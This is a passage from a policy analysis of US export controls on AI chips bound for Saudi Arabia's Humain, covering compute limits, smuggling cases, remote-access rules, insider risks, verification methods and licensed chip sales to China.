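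On the rough estimate above, the full Qualcomm deployment would take between 37% and 53% of that budget. Whether it fits depends mostly on how BIS counts Nvidia's October expansion. If all 27,000 GPUs count, and each counts as one GB300, at most 480 million TPP would remain, equivalent to 8,000 GB300s, which is too little for Qualcomm's racks. If the 50 megawatts for the American customer fall under a separate license, Humain would need only about 11,000 of the GPUs, and the remaining 1.4 billion TPP would be enough. But neither calculation includes AMD's systems or Humain's earlier Nvidia purchases, and each Vera Rubin chip would use more of the budget than a GB300. A full 200 megawatts of Qualcomm racks would therefore probably require a higher ceiling than the one announced in 2025, unless Washington has already raised it.

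### Market share and offshoring

The administration's main argument for selling to the Gulf is that these countries will build large data centers with or without American chips. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that refusing to sell would push them toward Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. Customers who build their software around one company's chips find it expensive to switch, so early sales could keep the region on American technology for years.

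The weak point in this argument, at least in 2025, was Huawei's limited supply. In June 2025, Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 of its AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to Chinese companies. The Abu Dhabi plan alone reportedly involved 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. Huawei could not have filled that order in 2025, so Washington had time to negotiate stricter terms. The argument becomes stronger as Huawei's production grows.

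Critics also object to replacing a rule with deals. The Biden rule gave every buyer the same published limits for three years, whereas a Gulf company now must wait for its government to reach an understanding with Washington. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned in May 2025 that the Gulf deals could be dangerous because the administration hadn't explained how the chips would be kept from China. Supporters can answer that case-by-case approval lets officials ask for more in return. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* anticipated that new restrictions might give Washington leverage in trade talks, and the UAE agreed to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home. But a company such as Qualcomm can't easily plan production around limits that officials negotiate in private and can change.

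Critics also worry that the deals move strategically important computing power out of the United States. A foreign government could seize a data center on its territory, cut off its electricity or use it as leverage in negotiations. The Biden rule addressed this by requiring American companies with universal status to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. The 50 megawatts that Humain has set aside for an American customer are a small example of the concern, since that customer's computing will depend on a Saudi site.

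How much this hurts the United States depends on whether electricity or chips are in short supply. Chips sent to the Gulf may add capacity that couldn't have been built at home if American data centers are waiting for electricity, but if chips are scarce, every rack installed in Riyadh means one fewer elsewhere. Amon's November remark that Qualcomm has a supply problem is weak evidence for the critics' view.

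Offshoring Qualcomm's racks is less worrying than offshoring a large Nvidia cluster, because Qualcomm designed them for inference. The market-share argument for exporting them is also weaker, because Humain already buys from Nvidia and AMD and would probably turn to one of them before Huawei if Washington refused to license Qualcomm's chips.

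## Could the chips or their computing power reach China, and what do the security conditions prevent?

Chinese companies could benefit from Qualcomm's racks in Riyadh in three ways. Smugglers could move the chips to China, Humain could rent computing power to a Chinese customer over a network (remote access), or a Chinese-linked company or employee could gain access from inside the data center. US law restricts all three, but it is much easier to detect that a rack is missing than that a remote customer is secretly Chinese.

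### Smuggling the chips

Humain couldn't lawfully resell a controlled rack without a new license. But smugglers have moved large numbers of Nvidia chips to China. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, some of which the smugglers had relabeled with a false brand name. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They allege that the group set up thousands of dummy servers to show auditors.

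Neither case involves Humain or a Qualcomm accelerator. Smugglers have had little opportunity to divert the AI200, since outside customers only began evaluating it in November 2026.

BIS wants sellers to catch such schemes. On 13 May 2025, the day it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, it issued three guidance documents, one of which lists warning signs of diversion. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* cites customers that received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls on China began, customers whose delivery address or parent company is unclear, and customers that share an address with a company on a US restricted list. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) adds customers with no apparent need for so much computing power. BIS recommends checking who owns the customer, getting written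 statements about how it will use the chips, and visiting the data center or sending an independent auditor. These recommendations are not binding, but BIS may punish a violation more severely if the seller ignored them.

Humain matches the first warning sign because it was only launched in May 2025, but so does every other new AI company. The remaining signs fit obscure middlemen better than a state-owned company with a public building program. Humain may find them more useful for checking its own customers and contractors.

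Qualcomm's racks would also be harder to smuggle than single cards. A full liquid-cooled rack draws 160 kilowatts, so the recipient would need a data center with suitable power and plumbing. But thieves could remove the cards, and the Supermicro case suggests that bulky equipment doesn't deter a well-organized group. The buyer's incentives probably matter more. A stolen AI200 would be worth less to most Chinese developers than a stolen Nvidia chip, because they have written much of their software for Nvidia chips and Qualcomm plans to sell them legal versions of its own chips.

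### Renting the computing power

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent advanced American chips abroad without anyone needing a license, because the export rules covered the movement of chips and renting did not move them. BIS decided in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

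Another of the May 2025 documents made a narrow exception for training. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) explains that a license may be necessary if someone knows that chips will train a model for a company headquartered in China, and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This applies to selling the chips, changing the use of chips already installed, and Americans who help with the training. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by ignoring strong signs of such use. Still, the government would have to show both that the customer is Chinese and that the purpose is military. The document also concerned training, whereas Qualcomm designed its racks for inference.

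The November 2026 rule is much broader. It requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center that will supply more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. BIS is concerned with running advanced models as well as training them, and the rule applies even if the customer has no military purpose. If Humain installed racks for Saudi customers and later rented them to a Chinese company, it would need a license for the change. Data centers that were already supplying this much to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license.

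At the rough estimate of 16,000 TPP per AI200 card, 12 million TPP is 750 cards, or about 13 racks. These would draw around 2 megawatts, 1% of what Humain plans to install. A Chinese customer might not be able to stay under the limit by splitting the racks between buildings, because data centers networked to work as a unit count together, according to Morrison Foerster.

BIS is less clear about whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them combined. It refers in one place to supplying "companies" headquartered in China and in another to supplying "an entity." If each customer has its own limit, ten unrelated Chinese companies could rent about 130 Qualcomm racks from Humain without a license. Companies will presumably raise this in their comments on the rule.

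BIS also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos for a social media feed, because it considers them less dangerous. But a recommender and a chatbot can run on the same accelerators, so the data center has to know who its customer is and what that customer is running. BIS will decide license applications case by case, so the requirement isn't a ban.

Chinese companies have used this route elsewhere. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data center. At roughly 40,000 TPP each, those chips would total more than seven times the new limit. The Indonesian case is weak evidence about Humain's customers, though.

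### Chinese companies and staff inside the data center

A Chinese company could also own the chips through a foreign subsidiary, though the seller would need a license wherever the subsidiary was. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide license requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule, some exporters asked whether the earlier requirement still applied. BIS confirmed that it did in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May.

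By then, some Chinese companies had reportedly bought chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* cites an estimate in the hundreds of thousands, which the South China Morning Post attributed to a single source. The true number is very uncertain because the headline refers to chips but the article refers to servers, which often hold eight chips each. A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the requirement had been in place since 2023.

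This confusion should not have affected the Gulf, where exporters needed a license regardless of who owned the buyer. The May 2026 guidance therefore closed a gap that existed in Malaysia but not in Saudi Arabia. Even in Malaysia, BIS let legitimate data centers keep using their existing chips until further notice.

Rules on chip sales are harder to apply to staff and contractors. A Chinese engineer with administrator access could give computing time to an outsider or copy an American customer's model without buying anything. The US government has addressed this risk in individual licenses. Axios reported in December 2024 that a license for a Microsoft-operated data center in the UAE required the company to bar staff from arms-embargoed countries and anyone on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted companies and people.

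G42 is the main reason for concern about insiders in the Gulf. In January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42's links to Chinese companies, including Huawei. The company denied improper links. The request described business relationships but did not document a case of chips or computing power reaching China.

The last of the May 2025 documents concerns Huawei's own AI chips. BIS presumes that the production of advanced Chinese accelerators, including Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, involved a violation of US export rules. Under General Prohibition 10, anyone who knowingly uses or resells goods involved in a violation can also face penalties. By publishing its presumption, BIS made it difficult for buyers to claim they didn't know. It made an exception for people who obtain a chip only to test it.

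Humain would therefore take a legal risk by installing Ascend chips beside Qualcomm's. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said the company won't buy any Huawei equipment, which would include network switches and storage that the Ascend guidance doesn't cover. But Humain could keep that promise and still rent American chips to a Chinese customer.

### What the Gulf companies have agreed to

The Commerce Department has not published the details of the security and reporting requirements attached to its November 2025 approvals for Humain and G42, including how often Humain must report, whether it must name its customers, and whether American officials can inspect its buildings. A license for Qualcomm's chips could have different terms.

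In July 2026, BIS removed the license requirement for certain buyers in the UAE, citing the country's commitments to protect American technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The exemption covers government agencies but not state-owned companies. G42 and its cloud company Core42 also qualify, but they will lose their eligibility unless they become US companies by 10 April 2027, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* gives the expiry date as 6 April, unless BIS issues a further notice.

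Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that American companies operating in the UAE, including Amazon, Apple and xAI, no longer need licenses for AI chips either. The government evidently considers American ownership an important safeguard. Such ownership gives US authorities more control over a company's managers and records, but a customer using a false name can fool an American cloud provider too.

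The most detailed public example of private assurances is Microsoft's agreement with G42. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, a few months after G42's chief executive told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware. The two companies developed binding assurances with the US and UAE governments, covering cybersecurity, physical security, export compliance and customer identity checks. They have described these terms but have not published the full agreement. Reuters reported in May 2024 that Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London if G42 broke its commitments, and that the companies were considering a separate, locked area for sensitive chips and models.

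Humain has no known equivalent arrangement with Qualcomm. Microsoft runs data centers and can watch how its partner uses them, whereas Qualcomm mainly supplies equipment. Qualcomm's engineers in Riyadh might notice missing hardware, but they would not necessarily see Humain's customer accounts.

The conditions address quite different problems:

| Condition | What is public | Smuggling | Remote access | Insiders |
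|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Required of Humain and G42; details secret | Useful if officials check the hardware | Useful if reports identify customers | Limited |
| Physical and network security | Required; details mostly secret | Strong | Weak against a paying customer | Strong |
| Limits on customers | November 2026 rule published; license terms secret | Limited | Main safeguard | Limited |
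| No Huawei equipment | Humain's pledge; G42's statements | None | None | Removes one possible way in |
| Operation by US companies | Announced for the Abu Dhabi campus | Useful | Useful | Strong |
| Matching investment | UAE commitment published | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect |

BIS said in July 2026 that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investments in American AI infrastructure. This gives the Emirati government more to lose if it angers Washington, but it doesn't help identify smugglers or hidden customers.

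### Counting racks and finding hidden users

An inspector could check Humain's Qualcomm racks with a list of serial numbers and a few days in the building. Counting cabinets would not be enough, given the alleged dummy servers in the Supermicro case. The inspector should also verify the chips' identities electronically and compare the building's electricity use with the number of racks supposedly running. If 100 racks were missing, the site's maximum load would fall by about 16 megawatts, which would be hard to explain.

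A Chinese company could use the chips remotely without moving any racks. Suppose a Chinese AI company sets up a firm in Singapore under a local director's name, and that firm rents ten racks from Humain to run a customer service chatbot. The power use looks normal and the firm pays its bills. Humain can check the firm's ownership, bank and internet addresses, but the real customer can hide behind intermediaries for all three. Keeping each account small would make the arrangement even harder to notice.

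Inference is in some ways harder to measure than training. A large training run occupies many chips for weeks, while inference often consists of short requests from many users sharing the same machines. Humain could also sell answers from a model it hosts instead of renting out the chips. BIS's summary of the November rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, which might include such a service, but it gives no method for converting a customer's requests into TPP.

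The AI200 supports confidential computing, which can hide a customer's data even from the data center's operator. This would help protect an American company's model from a dishonest employee in Riyadh, but it would also make it harder for Humain to see whether a customer was running a recommendation system or an advanced language model. Humain would have to rely more on knowing who the customer was.

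The security conditions probably work well against large-scale theft but much less well against a patient customer with a convincing front company. BIS has warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a worse export status. The threat of these penalties would give Saudi Arabia good reason to investigate a suspicious customer, but only after Washington or someone else had identified one.

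### Location checks and bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. One method is to time a chip's reply to a signed message from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Beijing is roughly 6,600 kilometers from Riyadh, so the round trip between a server in Riyadh and a chip in Beijing would take at least 66 milliseconds. A reply within 5 milliseconds would show that the chip was no more than 500 kilometers away.

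Nvidia has developed optional location software for its chips. Qualcomm's launch announcement for the AI200 listed confidential computing but no location check. Confidential computing usually lets a chip prove its identity cryptographically, so Qualcomm may already have part of what it would need for a location check. Such a check would not prevent remote access, because a chip in Riyadh would pass it even if someone in China were using the chip.

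The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, would give BIS explicit authority over remote use of controlled technology. BIS has since restricted some remote access by regulating the chips that make it possible, but Wiley's lawyers point out that the November rule narrows the old cloud exemption without abolishing it. The Act could give the controls a firmer legal basis. If it hasn't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

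### Does it matter if Washington sells chips to China anyway?

The US government itself licensed the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD accelerators to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that companies had applied to send 3.4 million. The buyers included Tencent, with 150,000 chips, and Alibaba, with 75,000.

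Even if all the approved chips were H200s, which have about the same TPP as the H100, they would total nearly 14 billion TPP. That is more than six times Humain's announced ceiling and at least 12 times the estimate for its whole Qualcomm deployment. It seems odd to worry about a Chinese company renting 14 racks in Riyadh when its competitor can buy tens of thousands of chips with US approval.

Supporters of the safeguards can reply that the licenses name their buyers, so the government can refuse a buyer. The approvals for sales to China covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), and Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips remain off limits. An H200 has about a quarter of the total processing performance (TPP) of a GB300, which Washington approved for Humain.

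BIS has also published conditions on sales to China. In January 2026 it required applicants to list remote users connected to China and several other countries. The buyer must screen out unauthorized remote users, and an independent laboratory must test each shipment. We know more about these terms than about those Humain accepted.

But naming a buyer is only useful if someone checks who the buyer is. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said that Nvidia's applications included two suspected smuggling fronts, Maginfra and New Matrix. The New York Times found their offices empty. According to the committee, Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as low in every application.

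The argument about weaker chips doesn't help much with Qualcomm either. An AI200 card probably has about the same TPP as an H200, and its slower memory should keep it below the bandwidth limit for case-by-case review. Qualcomm might therefore get a license to sell the ordinary AI200 directly to China. Sales would be small at first, because the January rule caps a product's shipments to China and Macau at half of what the exporter ships to US customers, and Qualcomm has only begun offering the AI200 to outside customers.

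China also received fewer chips than the approvals allowed. The records listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped" as of 11 May. Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from H200 and related sales in China, so a substantial number arrived, but the company says it has since stopped shipping them. Chinese companies that can't get enough chips at home have more reason to rent them abroad, which makes Humain's checks on its customers more important.
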